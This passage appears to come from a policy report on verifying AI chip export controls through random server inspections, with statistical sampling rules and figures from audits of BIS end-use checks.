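An inspector who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse most honest owners. The 59 sampled servers contain 472 GPUs. If owners replace 2% of their GPUs each year, about nine of the 472 will be replacements installed in the past year. Suppose the company has reported 90% of its replacements and is late reporting the rest. The inspector then has a 61% chance of finding at least one GPU that isn't in the registry, even though nobody has cheated.

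Repairs are the most common innocent cause of a mismatch. Until the company produces a record of the repair, the inspector can seal the new module and record its key to prevent another substitution. Single mistyped characters are also common in long lists. If the declared number differs from the label by one character and everything else matches, the entry only needs to be corrected.

Outdated firmware doesn't cast doubt on a GPU that has signed with the right key, so the inspector should record a match and list the firmware separately.

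In a fleet of 10,000 servers some will always be broken, and a broken server can't answer a challenge. The inspector should not skip it and draw another, because an owner could then describe every dummy as broken, and the sample would contain only genuine servers. The probabilities in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* are probabilities of detection only if a missing answer counts as a failure. In Johor, the inspector should open the broken server, confirm that it contains eight real modules, and test those modules in a working server. A GPU that won't run in any server stays unresolved until a repair company or the manufacturer has examined it.

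The inspector should also decide before the visit how many unresolved servers to accept. To be 95% confident of detecting a 5% false share, the inspector has to check 59 servers if accepting none, 93 if accepting one, and 124 if accepting two. Deciding afterwards is risky because the owner can always offer a plausible explanation for the last unresolved server.

American export inspectors already keep unresolved cases apart from violations. BIS rates a visit to a foreign buyer as "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find the goods. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years.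 They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so they left a case open more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

After an unverified rating, BIS staff are supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list and nominate it for the public Unverified List. A chip registry could take a similar approach by delaying new sales to an owner with many unresolved entries, without accusing the owner of smuggling.

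### How current inspections compare

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before the goods shipped and 1,786 afterwards, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88%. The checks cover every kind of controlled export, and the report has no separate figure for AI chips.

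The Bureau of Industry and Security checks very few exports to China after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 such checks for 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. The export total includes many harmless goods, so the share for sensitive items must be higher. But 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's computer system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Managers didn't know this until the auditors told them, because the system doesn't send reminders.

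The bureau's specialists also choose targets by risk rather than at random. They look for high-risk shipments in export records, mostly by hand, and the auditors found that their methods were inconsistent. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use the bureau's own targeting guide. Choosing by risk is a sensible way to find violations with few staff, but the results can't show how common violations are. The same applies to the State Department's checks on defence exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that fewer than a third of the cases closed in 2025 were unfavorable, but whether that is a high or low share depends on how the department picked them.

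A chip programme could combine random and targeted inspections. CNAS (2024) recommended a chip registry with random inspections to BIS in February 2024. In Johor, the inspector could use the random sample to estimate how much is missing, then check another twenty servers that look suspicious, such as those with recent repairs. The estimate must exclude those twenty, since they weren't chosen at random.

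Advance notice also weakens a check, because an owner who hears weeks ahead has time to rent a warehouse. In the process the auditors describe, a specialist tells the foreign government, the company or both about a coming check, and officers then arrange the visit through the embassy. Some warning is hard to avoid, since inspectors usually can't enter a building in another country without permission, but a purchase contract or export licence could require the buyer to admit them within a day.

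FDD (2026), an American think tank, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July 2026 that Chinese buyers of the H200 had to accept inspections as a condition of sale. He didn't say whether any inspections had taken place.
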